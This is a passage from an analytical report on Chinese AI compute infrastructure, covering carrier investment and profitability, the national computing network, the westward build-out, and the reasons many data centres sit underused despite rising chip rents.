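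The length of the loan is a harder problem, as it is for local projects. If the treasury sold 30-year bonds to pay for each new set of chips, it would eventually be paying interest on several generations of discarded chips. It would make more sense to use the longest bonds for buildings, power and fibre, and let the companies that run the sites pay for the chips.

### What the carriers spend on computing

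The state carriers are the obvious companies to provide AI compute, since they already own a third of China's data-centre capacity. Annual results from China Mobile, the largest carrier, show that its spending on computing, which includes ordinary cloud servers as well as AI equipment, barely grew in the first years of the AI boom.

| Year | Planned computing investment (billion yuan) | Actual computing investment | Capital spending of all kinds |
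|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | about 33.5 | 185 |
| 2023 | 45.2 | about 39 | 180 |
| 2024 | 47.5 | about 37 | 164 |
| 2025 | 37.3 | — | 151 (planned) |

China Mobile spent about 13% less on computing than it had planned in 2023 and about 22% less in 2024. Computing's share of its capital spending grew mainly because the company was finishing its 5G network and spending less on it. The two smaller carriers made a similar shift. For 2025, China Telecom planned to increase computing investment by 22% and China Unicom by 28%, while both cut their overall capital spending.

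China Mobile plans to buy more than 100 billion yuan of AI computing infrastructure in 2027, out of total purchases of more than 500 billion yuan (Li, 2026, *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*). The planned AI purchases are about 2.7 times the company's whole computing budget for 2025. The comparison is rough, because purchasing plans can include orders that the company pays for in later years.

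China Mobile expects its AI computing capacity to double in each of the next two years. EconoTimes' *China Mobile Plans 2027 Computing Outlay Above 100 Billion Yuan* (2026) reports that the company started building three very large computing parks in 2026, which should provide a combined 1.5 gigawatts. It plans to start two more in 2027, for a total of seven.

Based on ChinaTalk's estimates, Huawei hardware for 1.5 gigawatts would cost about $15.6 billion, and construction another $9 billion. China Mobile's 100 billion yuan is about $15 billion, so a full year of the new spending would almost cover the hardware for the three parks, but not their construction.

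### How much low-return investment they can carry

China Mobile has far more money to risk than any city computing company. Its 2024 results show how much it had left after its usual commitments.

| China Mobile in 2024 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 316 |
| Capital spending | −164 |
| Dividends for the year (73% of profit) | −101 |
| **Cash left over** | **51** |

Raising computing investment from 37 billion to 100 billion yuan would cost the company another 63 billion a year and, if nothing else changed, leave it about 12 billion yuan short. It could cover the shortfall by spending less on its phone network, borrowing or paying a smaller dividend. The company could clearly afford one year of investment at this level.

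Profits would fall more gradually. Suppose China Mobile buys 100 billion yuan of equipment that lasts five years, and customers pay just enough to cover the equipment's running costs. Depreciation would then reduce profit by 20 billion yuan a year before tax, or about 15 billion after tax at 25%. That is about 11% of China Mobile's 2024 net profit of 138 billion yuan.

If the company made the same purchase every year, annual depreciation would reach 100 billion yuan by the fifth year. That would reduce after-tax profit by 75 billion yuan, more than half of the 2024 total. At the same payout rate, dividends would fall from about 101 billion to 46 billion yuan. If the chips lasted only three years, profit would fall to the same level by the third year.

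This case is deliberately harsh, because the 2026 shortage of advanced chips means customers will probably pay more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Still, it suggests that China Mobile can tolerate a few years of poor returns at the planned scale, but not a decade of them without cutting dividends sharply.

The other carriers can absorb much smaller costs. China Telecom made a profit of about 33 billion yuan in 2024, and China Unicom about 21 billion. A single 100-billion-yuan purchase would cost 15 billion yuan a year, almost half of China Telecom's profit and nearly three-quarters of China Unicom's. Beijing will probably have to provide much of the capital if it wants China Telecom to operate a large part of a 2-trillion-yuan network.

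How the central government provides the capital would affect who records the losses. If the treasury gave a carrier money in exchange for shares, the carrier would own the equipment, and depreciation on the chips would reduce its profits. If the state kept ownership and paid the carrier a fee to run the sites, the carrier could make a steady profit even if the network lost money overall. Bloomberg's sources said who would operate the data centres but not who would own them.

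### How the state judges the carriers

The carriers' parent groups answer to the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the largest central state-owned companies. Since 2023 SASAC has assessed these companies on total profit and five ratios: debt to assets, return on equity, research spending as a share of revenue, output per worker, and operating cash flow as a share of revenue.

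Depreciation on a half-empty computing centre would lower a carrier's total profit and return on equity, but not its operating cash flow. SASAC treats research spending much like profit when it assesses executives, so that spending can help a carrier's assessment. However, buying servers to rent out does not automatically count as research.

All six measures apply to the whole company, so none sets a return target for an individual computing project. A carrier can therefore accept a low return on AI computing as long as its phone and broadband business earns enough to keep the company-wide figures up. A private data-centre company without another source of income could not do this for long.

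SASAC also wants more from the carriers than profit. In February 2024 it told central state-owned companies to build intelligent computing centres faster. That year it also began assessing executives partly on the stock-market value of their listed subsidiaries, which gives them a reason to protect dividends. Investors other than the state parent own about 30% of China Mobile and would bear that share of any fall in profit.

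Until 2025 the carriers seem to have put profit first. In 2024 China Mobile raised the share of profit it paid out as dividends and spent about 10 billion yuan less on computing than planned. American export controls may have contributed to the underspending by making good chips harder to buy. China Mobile's 2027 budget will be a better test of its priorities, because computing is now among the country's main infrastructure programmes and Chinese suppliers have more chips to sell.

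## The national computing network: moving work to where capacity is free

The central government wants to link data centres across China in a national computing network, so that work can go wherever capacity is free. A carrier or city earns nothing from idle chips, while a company elsewhere may be waiting for capacity. If the network worked well, it would raise the income of centres the state has already paid for, and it would cost much less than building new ones. The plan grew out of a simpler programme to put data centres where land and power are cheap.

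### From a western building programme to a national network

Officials call that programme Eastern Data, Western Compute (东数西算). Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) traces it to an NDRC plan of March 2020 and a pilot that September in Lanzhou, in the northwestern province of Gansu. The central government launched it nationally in February 2022, as a successor to three projects that carry water, electricity and gas across the country. According to Irene and Nick, the east then had 80% of China's computing capacity and the west had 70% of the country's renewable energy.

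In December 2023 the NDRC, the new National Data Administration and three other authorities issued an implementation plan that gave more weight to sharing capacity between regions. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported that the plan's main target was to have more than 60% of new capacity in designated hubs by the end of 2025. The hubs had reached that share by August 2025, according to China Daily (2025). But three of the eight hubs surround eastern megacities, so officials could meet the target without moving anything west.

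Later plans aimed to influence where computing work runs as well as where data centres are built. A 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, supported moving work that is not time-sensitive to the western hubs. It also directed cities whose racks were less than half full not to plan large new data centres, at least in principle. In 2025 MIIT called for common technical standards by 2026 and for nearly all public computing capacity to be linked by 2028.

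In April 2026 the computing network became one of the Six Networks, two months before Bloomberg reported the draft 2-trillion-yuan plan. Xinhua describes the current layout as "8+10+3": eight hubs, ten clusters of data centres, and three zones that plan computing and electricity together.

### Hubs, clusters and delay

A hub is a region, and a cluster is a place within it where developers are supposed to build. The three eastern hubs cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong coast. A fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, the two biggest cities in the west. The other four are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The clusters include Zhongwei in Ningxia and Zhangjiakou in Hebei, the province around Beijing.

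Distance matters because of latency, the time that data take to travel. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond (ms), and equipment along the route adds more delay. Officials have set three tiers of latency, and CAICT reported in August 2025 that the network had reached them.

| Part of the network | Latency | Distance light covers in fibre in that time |
|---|---|---|
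| Within a city or local area | 1 ms | 200 km |
| From a cluster to major cities nearby | 5 ms | 1,000 km |
| Between national hubs | 20 ms | 4,000 km |

These distances are for a one-way trip, so they halve if the limits apply to a round trip. Real cables also take detours, so MIIT's 2023 plan set another target of keeping latency between the main clusters to at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum.

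The Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres from Beijing, is well within that limit. Alibaba's data centre there has a one-way latency to Beijing of at most 2.1 ms, according to Inner Mongolia News' *算力规模全国第一后* (2026). That is at most 1.2 times the theoretical minimum of about 1.75 ms.

### Which work can move

The official plan keeps urgent requests near users in the east and sends storage and model training west (The Star, *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, 2026). In practice, latency is only one of several limits on moving work.

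| Work | Can it move far? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, backup, film rendering | Yes | Amount of data |
| Training a very large model | Yes, to one large site | At least 10,000 high-end chips in one place |
| Training or adapting a small model | Yes | Amount of data, and software |
| Chatbot answers | Mostly | Repeated calls to systems elsewhere |
| Driverless cars, factory control, high-speed share trading | No | Latency |

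Inference, or running a trained model, is often easier to move than the official division suggests. A typical question to a chatbot is a few kilobytes of text, and the answer takes seconds to produce, so the user would not notice another 20 ms. But the delay adds up if the software consults other systems many times. An application in Guizhou that made 100 successive requests to a database in Shanghai, at 40 ms per round trip, would spend four seconds waiting.

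The largest training jobs can run at almost any site that is big enough, but owners cannot easily link small centres to do the same work. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, and even a delay of a few milliseconds at each exchange can leave them idle. Ten centres with 1,000 chips each are therefore a poor substitute for one with 10,000. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more at the end of 2025, according to CAICT.

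CAICT writes that smaller centres can still run finished models, or train and adapt models with around ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. The network could bring customers for this work to many of the local centres that cities have built, but it cannot make those centres capable of training the most advanced models.

Longyou, a county in Zhejiang, has used the network to avoid building a large data centre. In 2024 a county-owned company set up a platform that rents capacity in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Guangdong and Zhejiang. It sends training jobs west and keeps inference in the east. CAICT reports that the platform offers just over 0.1 EFLOPS and has cut local companies' computing costs by 25% on average. Jiashan, in the same province, has about 150 times as much capacity in the first phase of its data centre. If demand falls, Longyou can stop renting,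 but the owner of a data centre like Jiashan's still has to pay for its equipment.

### Sending a job from Hangzhou to Inner Mongolia

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, near Shanghai, wants to use its 100 terabytes of video to train a small model in Inner Mongolia.

Moving work first requires finding a centre with free chips. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) reports that users often cannot find capacity, schedule it or use it well. Governments have had the same trouble because their statistics could not keep up with construction. Local platforms now list some of the available capacity, but they can impose local conditions. When Shanghai's data bureau (2026) invited suppliers to join its platform, it accepted only organisations established in Shanghai and required them to serve users in the city. An Inner Mongolian operator would therefore need a Shanghai company to take part.

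The Hangzhou company then has to check whether its software will run on the chips. Many developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and chips from Huawei or Cambricon use different systems. Engineers may have to adapt and retest the program, which can cost more than the company saves by using a cheaper centre. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists mixed hardware among the main obstacles, along with network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply and demand.

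Software can hide some of these differences. A Shenzhen company that CAICT presents as a success story schedules work across five types of chip and reports 78% utilisation. It works closely with chipmakers and local customers, which might be harder for an operator far from both.

Next comes the data transfer. These are the times for 100 terabytes if the company has the whole connection to itself.

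| Connection speed | Time to send 100 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 9.3 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 22 hours |
| 400 gigabits per second | 33 minutes |

China Telecom has opened 400-gigabit links from Hohhot to Beijing, Xi'an and Taiyuan, but many customers share such lines. Sending a box of hard disks by courier would be faster than transferring the data over a 1-gigabit connection. 中国证券报 reported in June 2026 that the yearly rent for a line, which could once exceed 1 million yuan, had dropped to 200,000–300,000 yuan.

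Pricing also affects whether the network fills idle chips. An idle chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, so a centre could gain by charging less at night, as many electricity companies do. The Hangzhou company could then save money by waiting. If the price is the same at all hours, customers whose work could wait have no reason to avoid the busiest ones.

Finally, the centre needs people who can keep the job running when equipment fails. A 2021 industry report that Irene and Nick cite found that north, east and south China had 87.5% of the country's data-centre specialists. "North China" usually includes Inner Mongolia, so the shortage is probably worse in Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. Ningxia's capital, Yinchuan, offers specialists salary subsidies, and the northwestern province of Qinghai offers them bonuses and housing support.

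Sending the resulting model back is quick. A model with ten billion parameters is about 20 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes.

Someone also has to choose the best centre for each job. Tang Daosheng, head of Tencent's cloud business, told 中国证券报 that matching different kinds of work to computing capacity is a very complex optimisation problem. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang, which sells computing capacity, argued in the same newspaper that customers should do the matching themselves because they care most about the cost. A central dispatcher could see more of the available capacity but would know less than the customer about how urgent a job is or how sensitive its data are.

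### What the network does so far

By September 2026 China had a national catalogue and marketplace for computing capacity, but little sign of a central dispatcher. The first ten provinces connected their platforms to the national one in August 2025, according to *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025). A year later the national platform was extending its links to all 31 provincial-level regions, and its marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and 200 service providers. At the industry's main conference that September, officials announced that the platform could monitor capacity across the country, according to *2026中国算力大会在河北廊坊开幕* (张, 陈 and 来, 2026). Monitoring helps users find capacity but does not move work to it.

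Some smaller networks already do more. The news site 环球网 reports that the National Supercomputing Internet connects more than 30 centres and serves over 800,000 users. One start-up used it to train an image model on 40 million pictures. Shandong province has pooled capacity from its 16 cities and neighbouring provinces, and says that average utilisation at the connected centres rose by 40%. The article does not give the starting level, so the rise could be, for example, from 20% to 28% or from 50% to 70%.

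The Chongqing city government (2026) wants access to 100 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2027. Part of it would come from a base in Xinjiang, in the far northwest, where the city hopes companies will build a cluster of at least 10,000 chips. Because that cluster would be built to supply Chongqing, the project would do little for existing centres that lack customers.

### What has been built and spent

China had 13.73 million standard racks in operation at the end of 2025 and 15.56 million by October 2026, according to 华龙网's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！* (2026). More than 70 transmission corridors now link the main hubs and regions.

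Figures for spending vary far more, because they cover different things. Hanso cites 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment in the eight hubs by August 2024. At ChinaTalk's estimated costs, that would build and equip about one 400-megawatt AI site. Guizhou alone invested more than 22 billion yuan in computing facilities in 2025, according to China Daily (2026). In Inner Mongolia, 20 leading private computing companies have together invested over 200 billion yuan.

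Another claim is that the programme has drawn in more than 1 trillion yuan. This is possible if the figure includes everything that companies and governments have spent in all eight hubs. At the costs ChinaTalk gives, a trillion yuan would pay for about 9 gigawatts of AI data centres, while Everlyn and colleagues counted 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China. But the hubs include the areas around Beijing and Shanghai, where companies would have built many data centres without the programme. The total would therefore be a poor measure of how much investment the policy caused, or of how much was public money.

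### Whether capacity moved west

Irene and Nick argue that most new capacity went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. Companies that outgrew Beijing built in Hebei, and those around Shanghai built in nearby parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. They cite a 2025 CAICT ranking led by Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Everlyn and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the western programme and demand for AI were moving the industry inland.

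Some of the disagreement is about timing. The energy research firm BloombergNEF found that more than half of planned data-centre projects are in the north and northwest, though those regions have far fewer centres in operation than the established cities. It expects the two regions to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028 and says they could have a third of the national total by 2030. Epoch AI's satellite images show one such project in Ulanqab, a 221-megawatt section of a campus that should be fully running by late 2027 or early 2028.

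Provincial figures for existing AI capacity give some support to both sides. Hebei Daily's *河北智算，全国第一！* (2026) gives the figure for Hebei, and the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives the one for Jiangsu.

| Province | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Date | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei | 556 | September 2026 | 25% |
| Inner Mongolia | 297 | June 2026 | 14% |
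| Guizhou | more than 135 | End of 2025 | more than 8% |
| Jiangsu | 65.5 | End of 2025 | 4% |

Hebei reports more capacity than Inner Mongolia and Guizhou combined, which fits Irene and Nick's argument. But they understate the western build-out when they describe it as a handful of data centres serving a sparsely populated region. Inner Mongolia and Guizhou together have about a fifth of national capacity, and much of it serves customers elsewhere. Ulanqab, for example, reports 165 EFLOPS, of which 65 is capacity that has spilled over from Beijing.

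The provinces may not all count capacity in the same way, since Hebei and Inner Mongolia both claim first place. Numerical precision can make an even bigger difference. An official figure put national AI capacity at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, while CAICT counted 748 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision three months later. New construction cannot explain most of that gap, so the lower figure probably uses 32-bit precision. Jiangsu's total may also use 32-bit precision, because it is only slightly higher than the 49 EFLOPS that CAICT reports for one project in Pinghu, a small city in Zhejiang. If so, Jiangsu's share is several times larger than the table suggests, which would strengthen the case that capacity stayed in the east.

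The clearest shift so far is towards a belt northwest of Beijing, from Zhangjiakou in Hebei to Ulanqab and Hohhot. These places have more land than the capital and plenty of wind and solar power, and data still takes only a few milliseconds to reach Beijing. Guizhou, a large and growing centre far from the coast, is the main exception. A remote city that builds a data centre because Ulanqab succeeded may lack Ulanqab's closeness to Beijing, and some western centres have stood largely empty.

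### Using up surplus wind and solar power

Beijing now has another reason to build data centres in the north and west. On windy or sunny days, power stations there can produce more electricity than local customers need or the grid can carry elsewhere, so operators have to switch some of them off (curtailment). Damien Ma points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) that the national energy plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as electricity demand to be planned together with wind and solar power. The previous plan treated data centres mainly as buildings that should use energy efficiently.

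The new plan promotes direct connections, which carry power from a wind or solar farm to a data centre on a dedicated line. The first began operating at Horinger, near Hohhot, in May 2025, and another followed in Ulanqab two months later, according to 每日经济新闻. Damien Ma thinks the policy also reflects foreign complaints about China's clean-energy exports, because more demand at home would give manufacturers another market. China exported a record 68 gigawatts of solar panels in March 2026.

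Data centres do not yet use enough electricity to absorb much of the surplus. Computing facilities on the western Inner Mongolian grid used 4.8 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 79% from a year earlier and equivalent to a constant load of about 1.1 gigawatts. The whole region has 174 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. Even if that capacity produced only a fifth of its maximum output on average, these facilities' consumption would equal about 3% of the wind and solar power generated. BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 2.4% of China's electricity demand in 2030.

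A direct connection also saves a data centre's owner little money. Hebei Daily puts the saving at about 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour. For ChinaTalk's 400-megawatt site, that would be about $86 million over three years, or just over 1% of the total cost.

Data centres also need power when there is no surplus. Owners want to run expensive chips day and night, but solar panels produce nothing after dark. New data centres in the region must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources over a year, but their owners can meet the rule partly by buying certificates for green power produced at other times. ChinaTalk estimates that the hardware costs about twelve times as much as the electricity, so an owner who switched off the chips when the wind dropped would lose far more on idle hardware than they saved on power.

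The computing network could in theory avoid this waste by moving the job to a site where the wind is blowing. But that site would need spare chips, and keeping chips idle for this purpose would usually cost far more than the electricity saved.

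## What idle data centres show

Sending work to idle chips helps only if customers have a use for those chips. Warnings about empty Chinese data centres spread in 2024, and by July 2025 the NDRC was assessing the whole sector after a three-year building boom, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). By late 2026, however, rents for some of the most wanted AI chips were climbing, while many older or less compatible chips were still little used.

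### What the published figures measure

Estimates for Chinese data centres range from 80% unused to more than 80% used, largely because they refer to different things. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the claim of 80% unused to Caiwei Chen's reporting for MIT Technology Review. Developing Telecoms relayed the Reuters figure, and Irene and Nick cite the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Che's *Tech war* cites the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC. Fang Lei, chairman of Jiuzhang, gave his estimate to China Securities Journal (中国证券报). The high usage figures come from CAICT.

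| Figure | What it refers to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Newly built computing resources | Chinese news outlets, by March 2025 |
| As low as 20–30% used | The emptiest data centres | Reuters, July 2025 |
| Under 50% of racks filled, under 30% of installed servers used | One centre in a western city | Science and Technology Daily, around early 2025 |
| Under 5% used | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Centre, 2024 |
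| Rarely above 20% used | AI chips that ordinary customers have rented | Fang Lei, June 2026 |
| Over 80% used | Centres in Ningbo and Lichuan | CAICT, November 2025 |

The 80% claim is the best known but the least informative. AIwire attributes it to Chinese news outlets and doesn't give the number of centres or define "unused", which could mean empty racks, servers without customers, or chips that a customer has rented but left idle. "Up to" also suggests that 80% is a worst case. The Reuters figure may describe much the same situation, since a centre that is 20% used is 80% unused.

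Science and Technology Daily described a single centre in more detail. A western city built it more than 20 kilometres out of town for the cool weather, cheap land and clean energy, and running it cost over 30 million yuan a year. Less than half the racks had servers, and those servers were less than 30% used, so less than 15% of the designed capacity was in use. A journalist could fairly describe the centre as under 30% used or over 85% idle, depending on whether they measured use against the installed servers or the designed capacity.

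The figure of under 5% is for ordinary servers, not AI chips. Companies often keep such servers lightly loaded so they can handle busy periods.

The high figures have the opposite bias, because CAICT chose Ningbo and Lichuan as good examples. It reports that utilisation at the Ningbo centre, on the Zhejiang coast, has been above 80% since the centre opened in January 2023. The Lichuan centre passed 80% within three months of going online, but CAICT calls this figure a "fill rate" and does not define the term.

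The official national rate, 71.4% in June 2026, counts only filled racks. Sixth Tone reported that the NDRC wanted at least 60% of the country's data centres "online" by the end of 2025. That target probably also referred to racks, and China may well have met it.

### How a centre can be 90% racked and 30% used

A hypothetical data centre has room for 100 racks. Its operator has put servers in 90 and leased out 70. An AI company leases 40 racks by the month to serve local businesses, which mostly use them in office hours. A research institute leases the other 30 and runs experiments on them about half the time.

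| | Racks | Share of time busy | Equivalent racks at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10 | – | 0 |
| Servers without a customer | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| AI company | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Research institute | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **27** |

Of the 90 racks with servers, the equivalent of 27 (30%) are in use, but customers pay for 70 (78%). That is close to the 70–83% that the Xuchang centre would need to break even. Because customers are paying for idle hours, the operator might cover its costs even if its chips are idle most of the time, so low utilisation does not prove that the owner is losing money.

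Fang compares these customers to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. He told 中国证券报 that most customers, apart from companies that develop foundation models, struggle to use more than 20% of the chips they rent for a single business. Fang has a commercial interest in this argument because Jiuzhang charges for the computing customers use instead of by time. But CAICT also wrote in April 2026 that leasing whole racks or bare machines no longer suits AI developers.

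Charging by use moves the cost of idle hours from the customer to the operator, who then has a strong reason to find other customers for those hours. This requires software that can switch the chips safely between customers.

### The chip-rental boom

Speculation on chip rental was probably the main cause of the glut, because it produced far more centres than demand for their planned service could support. This is a judgement, since nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributed.

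The boom began in spring 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and a month later Chinese companies were racing to stockpile chips, according to Sixth Tone. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) puts the price of an Nvidia A100, then three years old, at nearly 100,000 yuan when demand was high. Investors planned to buy chips while they were scarce and rent them to the many companies that wanted to train their own chatbots.

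In 2024, 144 companies registered large language models with China's internet regulator, but only about 10% of them, or roughly 14, were still investing in large-scale training by early 2025. China had nearly 150 AI computing centres in operation by late 2024, and almost 400 more under construction or planned, according to the Science and Technology Daily article. That is about ten operating centres for every company still training large models, and the biggest of those companies had their own computing capacity.

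DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company, probably deepened the slump in demand but did not start it. AIwire and Sixth Tone both give it much of the blame. Its R1 model matched leading American models with far less computing, and made it easier for small companies to stop training and adapt an existing model instead. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the glut was already visible. Wallstreetcn described lukewarm demand during 2024 and chips that owners had never unboxed. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, warned that local governments were building to suit suppliers' sales plans instead of demand.

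Some investors did not depend entirely on tenants, so getting a loan for a building could matter more to them than making it suit customers. According to AIwire, many had little experience of AI and were after subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. Fang Cunbao, a data-centre executive who has since left the industry, told Chen that early investors made money and later ones were just exploiting policy loopholes.

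### Clusters that were too small or hard to combine

Many centres were far smaller than the 10,000-chip clusters that the largest models need, so they could not have served the remaining training companies even at a low price. CAICT estimates that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, takes 90–99% of the computing needed to train a large model. It also says that about 90% of customers' use cases for training involve adapting smaller models. A small centre can therefore handle most kinds of training job but compete for only a small part of the total computing.

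Wuhan's centre has 0.4 EFLOPS of computing power, which on paper equals about 400 Nvidia H100s, or 4% of a 10,000-chip cluster. It may still be very useful to the city, since CAICT reports that it has attracted more than 400 companies.

Chinese chips made large clusters harder to build. According to Che, many government-backed projects had tacit orders to put Chinese hardware first, and engineers struggle to combine several brands of chip, especially in clusters of more than 10,000. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Che that Chinese chips worked only with certain models. A customer who wanted to use a foreign model needed Nvidia chips, which government centres often did not have.

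This problem grew as Chinese chipmakers sold more. According to CAICT, their share of the domestic AI accelerator market rose from 15% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, when they shipped over 820,000 of about 2.7 million accelerators. Each maker has its own software, so total capacity grew faster than the capacity any one customer could easily use.

### From training to inference

The shift from training models to running them also left centres selling the wrong product. A company training a model wants one large block of chips for weeks and may not care where it is, while a company running a finished model wants a small amount of capacity that it can increase at busy times and reduce afterwards.

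It is unclear when inference overtakes training in China. CAICT wrote in April 2026 that training still accounted for more than 70% of demand and that inference would later account for that share. But it also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that inference would reach nearly 73% of Chinese AI computing by 2025. The two figures may measure different things, but both organisations expected inference's share to grow.

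This mismatch is easier to fix than a cluster's size. Training chips can also run finished models, and CAICT reports that operators often choose them for inference for their large memory. The centre needs software that can divide the chips among many customers, and people who can sell to them. The shift probably explains a temporary loss of customers better than it explains chips that have stood idle for years.

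### Remote sites and inexperienced operators

Distance contributed less to idle capacity than reports of data centres in the desert suggest, because most AI work can tolerate the extra milliseconds of delay. Remote centres suffer more from having few local customers and specialists. Some also have machines unsuited to AI. According to Irene and Nick, a newspaper under MIIT reported in March 2026 that certain western hubs still consisted mainly of ordinary servers.

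Lichuan is a useful exception because its centre is small and far from the big tech companies. The operator installed models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and iFlytek, and used them for tourism, education, health care and government services. A small centre is easier to fill, and the local government may be an important customer. But the operator also chose services that Lichuan could use, whereas the centre 20 kilometres outside the western city seems to have been planned around cheap land.

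Inexperience made all the other problems worse. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Chen that the industry's troubles were largely the fault of companies and local governments that rushed in without knowing what to build. CAICT complains of a habit of "emphasising construction and neglecting operation" (重建设轻运营), though it says this is changing.

Inexperience ranks last among these causes because even an excellent operator could not have found enough training customers in 2024. Skill mattered more once demand recovered. China Telecom's Guangdong branch tuned the software on a cluster of Huawei chips and increased each chip's output on a large DeepSeek model by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4.3, depending on the task. An operator who cannot do this has to charge customers more for the same work or earn less from the same chips.

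### Rising rents and idle chips in 2026

The monthly rent for a server with Nvidia H100s in the area around Beijing rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). Such servers normally hold eight chips, so the rent went from about 11 to 16 yuan per chip per hour. At the November rent, a customer who kept the chips busy only 20% of the time would pay about 82 yuan for each hour that a chip was in use.

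American export controls bar the sale of H100s to China, and few new ones arrive. Their rent shows what customers will pay for a powerful chip with familiar software, so it is a poor guide to the income of a centre full of older or Chinese chips.

People throughout the industry describe a shortage. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told a conference in November 2026 that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global. He may have based this on brokers' estimates, cited by 中财网, of 417% growth in demand and 128% in supply, which is almost the same ratio. Tencent sells computing capacity and the brokers were optimistic about chip-rental companies, so both had reasons to emphasise scarcity. The estimates also don't measure how much customers would buy if rents kept rising.

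Use of Chinese AI services grew from about 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per day in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CAICT. 中财网 gives a more recent figure of 175 trillion.

Very little of this growth may have reached small local centres. CAICT cites more than 120 trillion tokens a day for ByteDance's Doubao models in March 2026. If that count and the national one use the same method, ByteDance handled about 86% of the national total. It rents data-centre space in large blocks, so its growth brings little demand to a city with a few hundred older chips.

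Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (July 2026) reported that lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused because of incompatible software, poor coordination between suppliers and customers, and inadequate scheduling. In *算电协同新变局①* (2026), the Chinese credit-rating agency Dagong likewise describes periodic shortages alongside long-term idleness.

At the November conference, Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network manager who wants operators to track three rates, called this combination "the real problem". Zheng pointed to three mismatches: large training clusters do not suit small inference jobs, chips in demand at peak hours sit idle at night, and places with cheap power lack customers.

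Data centre buildings can also be unsuited to AI demand. Everlyn and colleagues found high vacancy rates alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attributed this partly to the industry's origins in retail leasing, in which a landlord lets small amounts of space to many customers. AI companies want much more power in each rack, 30–100 kilowatts by Dagong's figures, compared with the traditional 5–10.

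Suppose an old data centre has 1,000 rack positions and 5 megawatts of power, enough for 5 kilowatts per rack. If an AI company installs 50-kilowatt racks, 100 of them will use all the power. The other 900 positions will stay empty, and counting racks would suggest that the building is only 10% full. Official statistics may avoid this error by converting to standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, but a visitor or journalist would see a nearly empty hall.

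Dagong notes that data centres reserve enough electricity to run every rack at full load, usually with a second supply as a backup, and then use much less. A half-empty centre can therefore tie up grid capacity that a busier one nearby needs.

### What became of the idle centres

Developers cancelled more than 100 data centre projects in 2024 because they did not make financial sense, according to a Reuters report cited by Developing Telecoms. The government had licensed at least 7,000 data centres since 2022, so the cancellations were a small share, although most of the 7,000 cannot have been sizeable AI centres.

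In early 2025 other investors were trying to sell for less than the market rate, and one industry source told Chen that everyone seemed to be selling but there were few buyers, as TechSpot reported. Goodrich expected the government to take over weak centres and give them to better operators, but it is unclear how often that has happened. The Hunan state company Huasheng agreed to buy Yixin, the private operator whose racks were only two-thirds full, but its motive was partly to replace a loss-making textile business.

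Owners who kept their chips could wait or change what they sold. Owners with spare H100s in early 2025 did well to wait, at least if interest payments did not force a sale. Owners of older chips were better off moving into inference, as Lichuan's operator did, or into other work. Sixth Tone suggests cloud computing, manufacturing and video games, but does not report that owners have made these moves.

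Cities have also pooled capacity from several centres on shared platforms. By late 2025 Shanghai's platform listed more than 18 EFLOPS, including some from Xinjiang and Hunan. Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, had connected 20 centres totalling about 3.6 EFLOPS, but its platform had served only 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of computing.

Wuxi's sales look very small for that much capacity. H100s with the same rated speed would have earned about 350 million yuan in a year at June 2026 rents, and the platform's sales were about 7% of that. The comparison is rough, because Wuxi's chips are probably less valuable and the centres also sell to customers directly. But it suggests that listing capacity on a shared platform doesn't attract many customers by itself.

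### Why more money would not have filled them

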